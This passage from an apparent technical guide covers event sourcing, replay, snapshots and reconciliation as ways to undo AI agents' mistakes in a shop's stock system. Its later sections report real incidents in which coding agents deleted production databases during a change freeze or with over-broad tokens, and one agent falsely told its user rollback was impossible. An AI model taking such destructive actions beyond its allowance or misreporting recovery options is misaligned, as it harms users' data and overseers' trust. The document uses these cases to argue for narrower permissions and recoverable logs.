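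Dudycz suggests keeping streams short, so that active streams contain events in an old format for only a few days. Developers first release software that supports both formats, then remove the old code in the next release. This keeps the code clean, but a manager may discover an agent's mistake months after the stream has closed. The shop should keep the code that converts old events for as long as it might want to undo an agent's actions.

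Converting events in place requires permission to rewrite history, which someone can misuse. Young once worked for a betting company where a colleague placed a bet on six races, waited for the first four to finish, and edited the bet on disk to match the winners. The edited bet won about $3.1 million in 2002, and the size of the win led investigators to him. Young recommends write-once disks for such systems. An agent that can run conversion scripts could likewise edit events to hide its own mistakes.

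Copying allows any change, including merging events or moving them between streams. When a company copies its whole store, as Rickard's team does, the copying can take one to three hours for 50 GB and a week or two for 10 TB, and the company needs twice the hardware in the meantime. Young estimates that the final switch to the new system takes a few hundred milliseconds.

Copying one stream inside a running system is riskier. Subscribers receive the copied events as new ones, so a program that emails customers about orders might email them again. Keeping the original identifiers lets subscribers recognise the copies, but if the conversion splits one event into two, they can't both keep the original identifier. The copying program also has to update references between events, such as event 4's causation identifier and the manager's reversal, which both refer to event 3.

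Overeem, Spoor and Jansen had already rated a similar set of techniques in *The Dark Side of Event Sourcing* (2017), using published work and interviews with three experts. They scored each technique on the changes it could make, ease of maintenance, speed and reliability, and only upcasting had no failing score. Upcasting cannot combine events from different streams, but the experts said such changes were uncommon. In the researchers' small trials of copying, users had no downtime, but the conversion took longer than expected because the read models also needed rebuilding.

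### When an old event lacks the data its inverse needs

An upcaster can rearrange the data in an old event but cannot recover data that was never recorded. For example, if the shop has two storerooms and the ReverseWriteOff command now has to name the one where the goods are, an upcaster cannot get that name from the first version of StockWrittenOff, which had no field for it.

In Young's sample code, the upcaster fills in a missing reason with a note that the event dates from before anyone recorded reasons. This is harmless because nothing depends on the reason. But if the upcaster filled in a missing storeroom with "storeroom 1", the reversal might send employees to an empty shelf. It should fill in "unknown" instead, and the undo procedure should stop until someone finds out which storeroom it was.

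Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the log. For example, replaying the earlier events can recover a value that a later event overwrote. An upcaster that handles one event at a time cannot do this, but a program that copies the whole stream can compute the old value and add it to the new event. In the storeroom case, the manager could check the agent's run log, since the damage report may name the room, or send someone to look.

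The shop should append the answer as a new event that refers to event 3. Overeem, Spoor and Jansen compare the two options for a web shop that splits each customer's address into a street and a number. Changing the old events gives every program a single format but removes the original address. If the shop instead adds an event with the split address, programs must handle both formats, but developers can still use the original to correct a bad split.

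Deliberate deletion creates the same gap. One of the 19 systems in the 2021 study keeps personal details in a separate store so that it can delete them on request without changing the events. If the shop did this, it could still put the stock back, but it might not be able to contact the customer who placed order C.

### Changes to the code

Replaying old events can also produce different results if the code has changed, even when the event format has not. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* divides these code changes into new features, defect fixes, and rules that vary by date.

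New features are the easiest changes to handle. If the shop wants a monthly report of damaged goods, it can run a new fold over the old events, as long as they contain the necessary details.

A bug is also simple to fix if it is in the fold. For example, if the code that builds the stock table left out reservations, the developers can correct it and replay the log. But if the bug was in a decision, such as a reorder rule that ordered too much, the shop has to undo the order.

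Fixing the fold also changes the results of queries about the past. Suppose the faulty table showed 100 units when the agent decided on the write-off. After the fix, a temporal query for that moment returns 70, which is the correct stock but not the figure the agent received. An investigator would have to get the 100 from the agent's run log or rerun the old code.

Fowler and Young choose different options from the free-hat example for rules that vary by date. Young would calculate sales tax once, at the time of the sale, and store it on the event, so that undoing the sale refunds the right amount.

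Fowler would keep the dated rules in the software and choose one by the date of the event. This is necessary for retroactive corrections. If a tax rises on 1 January and someone enters a December sale after that, the sale has no stored tax yet, so the software has to apply the old rate. Young accepts this design for accounting systems, where a transaction's date can differ from the date it was entered. A shop can use both designs by storing every result and keeping the old rules for late or corrected events.

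The hardest case is a defect in a dated rule. To correct an affected event, the system has to reverse it under the faulty version of the August rule and process it again under the fixed version. Fowler advises against building this unless a company really needs it.

### Changes to tools, prompts and models

An agent's tools can change meaning too. Suppose the write-off tool's *quantity* argument also switches from units to cases. Folding the domain log is still safe, because it doesn't use the old tool calls. Re-executing the agent's call for 60 units would request a write-off of 720, which the shop would reject because it had only 70. But an old call to write off 5 units would become a valid request to write off 60 units. Developers can avoid this by giving the changed tool a new name, or by converting old calls the way the upcaster converts old events.

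Other changes stop a recorded request from matching. The request hashes in Nakajima's ActiveGraph cover all the available tools, so rewording one tool's description changes the hash of every request that lists the tool, even if the agent never used it. Permissive mode then has to call the model again, which fails if the provider has retired the model. Switching models also changes the hash.

People can still read the old run, because that requires only the log. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, separates seven claims that the word "replay" can cover. They range from having an identical file to having an outside world that matches the log. The paper checks some of the claims on 5,540 public run logs, testing every position where someone might cut a log and continue from there:

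- At all 317,296 positions, the software could rebuild the state from the events up to that point.
- At 36,251 of them, about 11%, the cut fell between a model request and its result, so the record did not justify continuing the run.
- At another 120,969, about 38%, the software had to reuse a recorded result and not request a new one.

An edited prompt or tool definition can break that last condition in any system that looks up replies by hash. The logs also included 121 actual forks, which preserved all 16,625 copied events. None came after an external effect, so they provide no evidence about forking an agent that has already sent a payment.

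Updating the agent framework can change the result of a rerun even if every model reply is available. In one of Nakajima's tests, two pieces of code react to the same event. One sets a value to 1 and the other sets it to 2, so the final value depends on which runs last. A new release that runs them in a different order could therefore produce a different state. Folding the finished log, which means applying its events in sequence, would still produce the original state because the log fixes the order.

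Operators who want to investigate old runs should save the full prompt, the tool definitions, the exact model version, the reply and the version of the agent's code that produced the run. A hash of the prompt is not enough, because nobody can recover the text from it. Even with these records, operators cannot repeat an experiment on a retired model. If the shop tests a clearer prompt on a newer model and the agent no longer writes off the 60 units, either change could be the reason. Running the old prompt on the newer model would help separate the two.

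## Keeping replay fast enough for recovery

Replaying a long log takes time, and customers keep ordering while it runs. The time depends on what the system needs to rebuild. To handle a command, it replays the stream of one entity, which in the shop is a single item. To rebuild a projection, such as the stock table for a whole catalogue, it may have to process every event in the event store.

Loading an entity is usually quick. According to the documentation for patchlevel, an event-sourcing library, it becomes noticeably slower only with thousands of events. On a forum for the database EventStoreDB (now KurrentDB), the user david.lazaro reported that building a simple object from a stream of 31,000 events took 2 to 6 seconds.

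Agents' run logs are much shorter. In tests reported in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, replaying a coding conversation took a median of 4.1 milliseconds. The longest conversation, with 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds, or about 19,000 events a second. These replays are fast mainly because the logs are short. At the same rate, a company's log of 200 million events would take nearly three hours to replay.

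### Estimating how long a rebuild takes

Suppose a rebuild has N events to process and handles r of them per second, while a new events arrive per second. The backlog shrinks by r − a each second, so the rebuild takes

T = N / (r − a)

Replaying 200 million events at 20,000 a second takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes, if no new events arrive. If 2,000 new events arrive per second, it takes about 3 hours 5 minutes. If events arrive as fast as the rebuild processes them, the rebuild never catches up.

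Published values of r differ enormously:

| System | Events per second | Time for 200 million events |
|---|---|---|
| Blog statistics, original program | 30 | 77 days |
| ajohnston's KurrentDB projection | 750 | 3 days |
| david.lazaro's single stream | 5,000 to 15,500 | 4 to 11 hours |
| Blog statistics, improved program | 45,000 | 74 minutes |

These systems did different work on different machines, so the table shows the range and does not rank the products.

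The blog figures come from *Processing 11 million rows in minutes instead of hours* (2026), which describes rebuilding visitor statistics from 11 million stored page visits. At 30 events a second, the job would have taken about four days, according to the follow-up, *Once again processing 11 million rows, now in seconds* (2026). The program was sorting the events by an unindexed column, and removing the sort raised the rate to 6,700 events a second. Several smaller changes, including a fix to the programming framework, raised it to 14,000, and sending database updates in batches raised it to 19,000. The blogger then put each batch in one transaction, so that the database forced data onto the disk once per batch instead of once per update. This raised the rate to 45,000, enough to process all 11 million events in about four minutes.

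Someone replaying a log to undo an action should be careful about copying the first change, because databases don't guarantee the order of rows unless a query asks for one. Visit totals are the same in any order, but stock levels can be wrong if a reservation is replayed before the stock count it followed. Sorting by an indexed event number keeps events in the right order without slowing replay much.

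A projection can keep up with new events and still be slow to rebuild. *How do I improve?*, by ajohnston, describes a KurrentDB server that could handle 10,000 to 14,000 transactions a second, but its one projection processed only 750 events a second because it ran on a single-threaded JavaScript interpreter. The company produced about seven events a second, so the projection normally kept up, but resetting it took days. The reset also invalidated everything built from the projection's output, which then had to be rebuilt too. Operators should therefore time a full rebuild before they need one.

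### Taking and keeping snapshots

Snapshots shorten the loading of long streams. Dudycz, in *Snapshots in Event Sourcing*, gives the example of a bank account with three transactions a day for 17 years, which adds up to 18,615 events. With a snapshot from yesterday, the bank would have to load only about three of them. Dudycz lists four common times to take a snapshot:

| When | Advantage | Drawback |
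|---|---|---|
| After every event | loading needs only the snapshot | adds a write each time, or may lag if a background program does it |
| After every N events | limits how many events remain to replay | loading still reads up to N events |
| After a particular event, such as the end of a cashier's shift | follows the rhythm of the business | a busy shift can contain many events |
| At fixed times, such as once a day | easy to schedule | a burst of events between snapshots slows loading |

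Axon Framework, a Java toolkit, can also take a snapshot whenever loading an entity exceeds a time limit. Axoniq's *Snapshotting* gives an example that combines a 500-millisecond limit with a limit on the number of events.

Developers can keep snapshots in the event store, in another database, or in memory. Memory is fast, but a restart erases the snapshots, and many entities may then need a full replay at once. Dudycz regards snapshots as a last resort and prefers shorter streams, partly because a change to the entity's structure can make old snapshots unreadable.

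If a snapshot is unreadable, the system can rebuild it from the events as long as they still exist, which takes time but loses no information. Axon ignores any snapshot that has the wrong version or that it cannot convert, and replays the whole stream. If someone deletes the events from before a snapshot, the snapshot becomes the only record of that period and can no longer be safely discarded.

### How a correction invalidates snapshots

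Suppose the shop took a snapshot after event 4, when the stock was 10. If the manager appends the compensating event, the snapshot stays valid. Loading starts from 10, subtracts order B's 8 units and adds 60, which gives 62.

If the manager instead rejects event 3 retroactively, the snapshot is wrong because it already includes the write-off. Loading from it gives 2 units, but a full replay without event 3 gives 62. Axon's compatibility checks would not catch this, since the snapshot has the right version and a readable format. The correction procedure therefore has to discard every snapshot taken after the mistake, including copies in each server's memory. Changing the snapshot version, which patchlevel describes as a way to invalidate snapshots, is simpler but also discards the good ones from before the mistake.

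In a store of 200 million events, a correction at event 120 million leaves at least 80 million to replay. The total depends on which older snapshots the company has kept:

| Snapshots available | Events to replay | Time at 20,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| One just before the mistake | 80 million | 67 minutes |
| One every 50 million events | 100 million | 83 minutes |
| Only the latest | 200 million | 2 hours 47 minutes |

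With 2,000 new events arriving per second, the 67 minutes become 74.

By default, Axon keeps only the latest snapshot of each entity, although Axoniq says future versions may keep several to allow rollbacks. One snapshot is enough for crash recovery, but a retroactive correction needs one from before the mistake. AWS recommends setting the snapshot schedule by how much recent data a company can tolerate losing. For undoing an agent's actions, the time that mistakes usually go unnoticed matters more. If the shop's staff typically find them within two weeks, the shop should keep some snapshots longer than that.

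A snapshot of a projection is a copy of its table together with the number of the last event it includes, and a replay from the snapshot needs both. Axoniq's *Streaming Event Processor* describes restarting a replay from a chosen date, a feature that version 5.0 of Axon lacks. If the shop restarted its stock table from 1 March without first restoring the table to its state on that date, it would subtract every later reservation twice.

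### Shortening the wait

A compensating event avoids the rebuild, so the shop can put the 60 units back on sale immediately and correct its historical reports later. When the shop needs a retroactive correction, it can replay fewer events or process them faster.

If the mistake is only 1,000 events old and all of those events are reversible, the system can reverse them and replay the valid ones in well under a second. Replaying from a snapshot 9 million events earlier would take seven and a half minutes.

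Replay is faster when only the affected streams are rebuilt. The mistaken write-off concerns one item, whose stream has six events. Marten, an event-sourcing library for the Postgres database, can rebuild a single stream's projection, though its *Rebuilding Projections* calls the feature crude. This works for a table with one row per item, but not for a report that combines many items, such as monthly losses. It also requires knowing which streams the mistake affected.

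Replay can be faster if it skips irrelevant events. For example, rebuilding a stock table doesn't require change-of-address events. Marten's *Optimizing for Performance and Scalability* describes an index by event type that lets the database go straight to the events a projection needs. The index takes up space and slightly slows every append, so Marten recommends it only for slow rebuilds.

Replay can be split among parallel workers as long as the events for each item stay in order. *Backfill and Rebuild*, from the documentation of the PHP framework Ecotone, claims that ten workers will fill a new projection ten times as fast as one. In Marten's load tests, however, running more than about four rebuilds at once on the same database brought little further gain and used more connections.

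KurrentDB's experimental projection engine processes four partitions in parallel by default, according to Kurrent's *Projections engine V2*. It might help ajohnston, but a Kurrent staff member warned that it would not cut the time from days to hours.

Archiving old events to cheaper storage keeps the main database small, but it can slow down a correction that reaches far back. Kurrent's *Archiving* says that archived data stays readable but takes longer to read. In Marten, archiving can also change the result of a replay, because background projections skip archived events unless developers configure them otherwise. If the shop had archived the stream of a discontinued item, a rebuilt sales report would leave out that item's sales.

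A business can "close the books" on a stream at a natural point, such as the end of a cashier's shift, and begin a new one with the closing balance. This keeps streams short, but the closing balance is an event in the official record and can't be discarded like a snapshot. If an agent made a mistake in a closed period, the opening figures of all later periods may contain it, so adding a compensating event to the current period is usually simpler than correcting the earlier ones, as with closed monthly accounts.

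### What users see during a rebuild

| Method | What readers see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the table and refill it | missing or half-finished figures | the table is unusable until the rebuild ends |
| Replace one entity at a time | a mixture of old and corrected entities | totals across entities are unreliable |
| Build a second table, then switch | complete figures that still contain the mistake | needs extra storage and processing |

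Emptying the table is acceptable for a small internal report, but a second table is safer for a shop that stays open. In Marten, a new version number makes the projection write to separate tables, which new servers build while the old servers keep serving customers. Whizbang, another event-sourcing library, keeps the old table as a backup after the switch, so the operator can go back to it if the new one is wrong.

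For projections that also send messages, Marten has an option that stops the new version from sending any until it passes the point the old version had reached when the new one started. If the old version keeps running past that point, both can send messages about the same events. Marten's guidance is to stop the old version by the time the new one starts, but the old version's table then gets no updates during the rebuild.

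Interruptions matter more when rebuilds take longer. FactCast's *Projection Bootstrapping* describes rebuilds that resume where they stopped, whereas Marten restarts a cancelled rebuild from the beginning.

### Agents that act on outdated figures

While the shop builds its second table, the old one may show 2 units for more than an hour. An employee who knows about the repair will ignore that figure, but a purchasing agent receives only the number 2 from its tool and may order another 90 units. Recovering from one agent's mistake would then have caused a second unnecessary order.

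Checking commands against the event store prevents only some of these errors. Suppose the shop refills its table in place, and an agent reads the stock just after the replay has processed event 1. The table shows 100 units, and the agent tries to reserve 90 for a customer. The system folds the item's stream, finds too few units and rejects the reservation. But it would accept a mistaken purchase, because ordering 90 units is valid at any stock level.

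A tool can help by returning the table's status along with the number. JasperFx's *Projections* describes a monitoring screen that shows whether a projection is rebuilding, the last event it has processed, and how far it lags behind the newest event. The shop could include the same details in its tool results. However, the old stock table can have a lag of zero and still include the mistaken write-off, so the tool result also needs a warning that a correction is pending.

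For decisions with serious consequences, the tool should read the item's own stream, with any rejections applied, instead of the table. A short stream loads quickly even when the full rebuild takes hours. Marten's developers tested skipping one such freshness check, which looks up a stream's current version before using a saved copy. Skipping it saved 0.19 milliseconds out of 13.2, but they kept the check because skipping it removed the protection against conflicting writes.

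Some decisions, such as how much to spend on stock this month, depend on totals from the whole store. The operator should pause agents that make these decisions until the corrected table is in use. ajohnston applies a similar rule to ordinary delays, adding new events only when the projection has caught up and its buffer is empty. After that change, the server processed more than 10 million events without a crash.

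## Finding and repairing changes the log did not record

Every undo method described so far assumes that each change to the data began as an event. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* calls this guarantee the key to the pattern. A crash can break it by leaving a change without a log entry. An agent can also break it during ordinary work by changing data directly instead of through a command.

### How an agent's changes bypass the log

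An agent with a database login can change a projection directly with an SQL statement. Under Microsoft's *Materialized View pattern*, such a view is "never updated directly by an application", but to an agent the stock table looks like any other table. Dudycz points out that a program can save new events and update the read models in a single database transaction. In such a system, the agent's login may let it change the events too.

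If the agent inserts a row directly into the event table, the row bypasses the checks that a command would have to pass. For example, the row might record a write-off of 80 units when the shop has 62, and replay would still apply it, giving a stock count of −18.

The live table may not show the inserted row. Marten's *Async Projections Daemon* explains that background projections process events in numerical order and miss an event added at a number they have already passed. Marten checks for such events for an hour after skipping a gap in the numbers, and it repairs projections that cover a single stream. Other projections stay wrong until someone rebuilds them. Marten's developers built this check for transactions that commit late, so a shop should not rely on it to catch rows inserted by hand.

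Files can also change without a record. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves the state of the code before each user prompt so that the user can rewind. According to Anthropic, it tracks only edits made by its file-editing tools, so rewinding does not restore a file that the agent changed with a shell command. The record also omits most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) and most changes that people make outside the session. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. Git compares the files themselves, so it can detect a change to a tracked file whichever program made it.

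Other changes happen on somebody else's computers. An employee might cancel the supplier order on the supplier's website, or an agent might refund a customer from the payment company's administration console. The shop's log would still show 90 units on order and no refund.

An unmodelled operation is a change that has no event type in the system. Suppose the shop lends five units to a photographer. If the agent records this as a write-off, the stock count is right, but the loss report wrongly includes the five units. If the agent edits the stock table instead, the log has no record of the loan.

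| Change | Live table | Table rebuilt from the log |
|---|---|---|
| SQL update to the stock table | includes it | leaves it out |
| Row inserted into the event table | may leave it out | includes it, valid or not |
| Order cancelled on the supplier's website | leaves it out | leaves it out |
| Breakage that nobody entered | leaves it out | leaves it out |

Comparing the live table with a rebuilt one can reveal the SQL update and the inserted row. The shop has to compare its records with the supplier's to find the cancelled order, and someone has to count the shelf to find the breakage.

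### A correction that disappears at the next rebuild

After the manager appends event 7, the shop has 62 units. An employee then drops a carton and breaks 12 of them. The agent learns of the breakage and sets the figure in the stock table to 50. The shelf holds 50 intact units, so the product page is correct.

A week later, the developers rebuild the stock table to add a column. Replaying the seven events gives 62. The rebuild produces no error because the software has replayed the log correctly. The shop begins to offer 12 units it does not have. The agent's run log contains the SQL statement, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

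The patch causes problems even before the rebuild. The system checks commands against the item's stream, so it would accept a reservation for 55 units while the product page shows 50. The next ordinary event may also erase the patch. If a customer reserves 5 units, a projection that subtracts them from the number in the table writes 45, but one that recalculates the stock from the stream writes 57.

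### Correcting from the wrong figure

Suppose that, before the rebuild, an employee counts the stock on the shelf and finds 48 units, because two more have gone missing. The stock table shows 50, so the employee submits a command to write off 2. The table now matches the shelf, but the log gives 62 − 2 = 60. The employee calculated the correction from the table's figure of 50, which was not in the log, but should have calculated it from the log's 62, as 48 − 62 = −14.

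An overwritten table makes this kind of error much harder to repair. In Dudycz's hotel, the developers had to base their second repair on data the first had changed, so they looked for booking dates in old confirmation emails and guessed the rest. The shop can calculate the correction again from 62.

### Comparing a rebuilt table with the live one

If the developers suspect direct changes, they should not rebuild the stock table in place. The agent's figure of 50 exists only in that table, and overwriting it would destroy the main clue that 12 units broke. A safer procedure keeps both versions:

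1. *Save the live table*, along with the number of the last event it includes.
2. *Replay the log into a separate table.* *Projection Rebuild*, a guide to rebuilding read models, also applies the events to a fresh target. For the comparison, the replay should stop at the event number from step 1, or recent orders will look like errors.
3. *List the rows that differ.* For the shop's item, the live table has 50 and the rebuilt one has 62.
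4. *Find the cause of each difference*, and check which figure is true.
5. *Append a reconciliation event* for each true change that the log lacks.
6. *Let the new table catch up*, check its figures, and switch readers to it.

Most of the work is in step 4, because differences that look alike can need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entered a true change directly | the 12 broken units | append a reconciliation event |
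| Someone entered a false change directly | the agent edited the wrong item's row | use the rebuilt figure |
| The projection's code had a bug | the table ignored some reservations | fix the code and replay |
| The live table missed a valid event | a reservation arrived late | use the rebuilt figure |
| An event skipped the command's checks | the write-off of 80 units | investigate, then compensate or reject it |

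The run log can help identify the cause. If an agent changed 3,000 rows with one SQL statement, an investigator who finds that statement can deal with the rows as a group, though someone still has to check whether the changes were correct.

Fowler allows either the event log or the current state to be a system's official record. The shop has chosen the log, so corrections belong there. An employee still has to look at the shelf to find out whether 12 units are broken.

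For the broken units, the event could be called StockReconciled. It should contain the figure from the log (62), the counted figure (50), the difference (−12), the reason, the name of the person who checked, and the agent's run, if known. The fold then applies the difference. If a customer reserves units between the count and the append, the employee has to recalculate the difference.

The switch in step 6 matters because the old table already includes the breakage. If the old table processes StockReconciled, it subtracts the 12 units a second time and shows 38. The rebuilt table goes from 62 to 50.

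Cratis, which develops the event store Chronicle, advises developers to check the values in records with older events, as well as whether those records exist, after any rebuild that fixes a projection's rules. Cratis adds that "replay cannot invent a value that was never recorded", so the shop needs StockReconciled before a rebuild can give 50.

The shop could run steps 1 to 4 every night to find a direct change before many later decisions depend on it. Some systems can report such a change sooner. Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, normally sends other programs an event describing each change. Salesforce's *Gap Events* covers cases where it cannot do so, including changes made directly in its database, such as a data cleanup. A gap event contains the type of change and the record's identifier but none of the new values, so the receiving program must fetch the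 current record.

The shop could copy this idea by having the database record the item, time and account for every change to the stock table that the projection program did not make. This record would not be enough to reverse a change, but employees could use it to see which shelf to count.

### When the events are gone too

If an agent deletes the event store, the shop has no log to reconcile with or replay. If the stock table survives, the shop can start a new log with 50 units as the opening balance, but it cannot use that log to undo earlier changes. Several agents have deleted whole production databases, and whether an event log would have helped depends mostly on where the company stored it.

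In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself, so an event log would have saved little additional data. The agent's answer could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and stopped trying. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

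In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes losing the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating resources that already existed. To undo this, Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the real platform. Terraform then deleted the platform, including the database and every snapshot Grigorev could see.

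The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

An event log in the same database would have been deleted with it, but a copy in a separate account would have preserved the students' submissions. A log of the resources that the agent's own run had created might have prevented the deletion altogether. The agent needed that list for the cleanup but used a list of everything Grigorev owned. Like a stock correction calculated from the wrong figure, the cleanup was based on the wrong data.

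PocketOS, the car rental platform, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers still had active subscriptions at the payment company but no account in the restored database.

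Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all of the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

PocketOS might have gained the most from an event log, if it had stored the log with another provider instead of on the deleted volume. The log would have held every booking since the three-month-old backup, so the company could have restored the backup and replayed the later events without waiting for Railway. Payment records and emails served the same purpose less well because they weren't designed to hold all the details of a booking.

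Agents with newer models have had similar accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one and backups saved only part of the data. Deletions like these get attention because people notice them at once. Reports of them do not show how often agents change a single figure, as the shop's agent did, because such a change can go unnoticed for months.

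### Giving agents commands instead of write access

The shop's agent could not have set the stock to 50 if its account had been able only to read the table and submit commands. Each program needs different permissions:

| Account | Submit commands | Stock table | Event store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | yes | read | none, or read |
| Program that handles commands | no | none | read and append |
| Program that updates projections | no | read and write | read |

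None of these accounts can edit or delete events. According to Microsoft's event-sourcing guidance, an event-sourced system only has to read from the store and append to it. If one program saves events and updates projections in the same transaction, it needs both sets of write permissions, but the agent still needs neither set.

Kurrent's *User authorization* lists separate permissions for reading, writing and deleting a stream, and for reading or writing its metadata. In an example from Kurrent's documentation, a writer can read and append, while only administrators can delete the stream or change its metadata. The restriction on metadata matters because KurrentDB can keep a stream's access list there. The shop should give the writer's role to the program that handles commands, not to the agent, because an agent with that role could append a write-off of 80 units without any check.

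Permissions protect data only if they are narrow. Crane says the token the agent used at PocketOS was created to manage domain names, and that Railway did not offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab disputes the second claim, listing tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with access to the whole account. The shop should therefore test what each agent's credentials allow, since that may not match what they were created for.

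Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs it himself. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. An agent whose account lacks write permission cannot change the stock table, whatever statement it writes, so nobody has to predict each mistake in order to forbid it.

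Hosting companies can also delay deletions. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that volumes deleted through its API are now recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already were. The delay would protect an event store as well as an ordinary database, if someone notices the deletion in time.

The agent should call outside services through the shop's gateway, which can log the calls, and should have no login of its own. ESAA applies a similar rule to files by having a separate program write them. Employees will still use the supplier's website and the administrator's console, so the shop needs to keep comparing its records with the supplier's and counting the stock on its shelves.

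### A command for changes nobody planned for

If an agent or employee has no suitable command, removing their write access leaves them unable to record something true. Dudycz once saw a hotel checkout get stuck on a blocked financial account, which held up the entire nightly audit. Only a data migration or an urgent software fix could resolve it. When a business says that something can never happen, Dudycz recommends asking how often it happens and giving users an operation that corrects it.

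The shop can provide a general command called AdjustStock, which takes an item, a change in quantity and a mandatory reason. For the dropped carton, the agent would submit −12 with the reason "carton dropped in storeroom". The system would check that at least 12 units were available and append a StockAdjusted event. Every later rebuild would give 50 units. If the dropped units turned out to be undamaged, the manager could reverse the adjustment like any other event.

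A general command also makes it easier for an agent to record a mistake, so the shop might let the agent adjust up to 20 units on its own and require an employee to approve anything larger. The limit should apply to each item's daily total, because otherwise ten small adjustments could do as much damage as one large one.

AdjustStock is less informative than a specific event, because a StockAdjusted event with a difference of −5 could mean a loan, a theft or a counting error, and each needs a different remedy. Broken units that an agent enters with AdjustStock will be missing from the loss report unless the report takes the recorded reasons into account. The developers should review those reasons regularly. If loans to photographers keep appearing, the developers can add StockLent and StockReturned events, with commands that record who has the goods and when they are due back.

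## Choosing between event-sourced systems and logs added later

The shop's manager could correct the mistaken write-off because the shop already kept its stock as a log of events. Many systems that agents work with store only current values, and some belong to other companies. Someone who gives an agent tools for such systems has five options:

- *Require event sourcing.* The agent may change only systems that store their data as events.
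- *Add a recording gateway.* The existing system stays as it is. A program in front of it records the agent's calls, along with the data for reversing them.
- *Derive events from database changes.* Separate software reads the database's own log and turns each changed row into an event.
- *Rely on snapshots.* The company saves copies of its data and restores one after a mistake.
- *Hold effects.* The agent's changes stay provisional until a program or a person has checked the task.

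| Option | Changes it covers | Reason for a change | Removing one action and keeping later work | Main cost | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event sourcing | all that go through commands | in the event | yes | redesign and training | records requests, cannot take them back |
| Recording gateway | only calls that pass through it | for the agent's calls only | often, if it saved the old value | a reversal for every tool | can log, delay or refuse calls |
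| Database changes | every changed row, whoever changed it | missing | sometimes, by calculating the difference | running the software and storing its output | none |
| Snapshots | everything in the copied data | missing | no, unless the database can merge versions | storage | none |
| Holding effects | actions by the tools it controls | for the current task | only before the changes take effect | delays and approvals | can stop a call before it leaves |

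### Recording calls at a gateway

Suppose the shop has only a stock table, and each change overwrites the previous figure. When the agent writes off 60 units, the gateway reads the old figure, 70, passes the call on, and saves both figures with the identifier of the agent's run. The manager can later add the 60 units back. But customers order through the website, so the gateway's log doesn't contain order B or order C. The manager therefore cannot use it to find the customer the shop turned away.

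Lyu and colleagues build each CoAgent tool in three parts. The first saves what is needed to reverse a change, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and all its rows. CoAgent deletes these copies when the agent's session commits, because it allows no undo after that. A shop that may discover a mistake weeks later would have to keep the copies longer.

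*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs each file operation with the file's previous content, so a user can undo it with one command. OpenDev keeps only the last 50 operations in memory and continues running even if it fails to write the log to disk. This suits a programmer who notices a bad edit within minutes, but a gateway for business records should refuse a call if it cannot save the old value first.

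Someone also has to write the operations that undo an agent's actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds these to existing agent frameworks, pairing each one with the tool operation it reverses. Developers could instead prompt the model to recover from failures, but the model would then have to infer how to do so from its context and the tool descriptions.

The gateway needs permission to run a reversal too. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that allows an action under some condition also allows its compensation if the condition stops holding. According to the paper, compensation gets harder when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

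### Reading changes from the database

Debezium, the program that can relay messages from an outbox, can also report changes to ordinary tables. According to Red Hat's *High level overview of Debezium*, it captures every row-level change in each table, in order. In an example from the database company Cockroach Labs, the record of a change contains the row before and after a name was changed from Alice to Alicia, along with the type of change, the table and the time.

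This software would record a change to the shop's stock even if someone had typed it directly into the database, so it covers more than the gateway. But arc42 describes the result as "row deltas without domain intent", so the manager still could not tell the write-off from order B. Some row changes have no business meaning, such as changes between the internal sub-states that an order system keeps for each order in Verma's example. Order C would leave no trace unless the shop saved declined orders in a table.

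A company can combine both methods. If the agent's tool saves its call identifier in the same database transaction as the stock change, developers can match the agent's row changes to calls in the gateway's log. Any row change without a matching call came from somewhere else. For a system that nobody wants to rebuild, this is probably the best record available, although it lacks the reasons behind changes made outside the gateway.

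### Snapshots and branches

Restoring an ordinary snapshot discards all later work, as it would with order B. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some hosted databases can also create a writable copy, but cannot merge its changes back into the original. Their system adds merging to the MatrixOne database. An agent works on a branch of a table, the software lists the rows that differ, and a merge applies the agent's changes to the live table. The merge compares both versions with their common starting point, so it keeps changes that each version made to different rows.

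Creating a branch takes little time or storage because the branch shares unchanged data with the original. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and about 314 KB, compared with 115 seconds and 34 GB for a full copy. Merging a branch with 1,000 changed rows took 0.35 seconds, and merging one with a million took 16 seconds. The tests did not examine how well people recover from an agent's mistakes.

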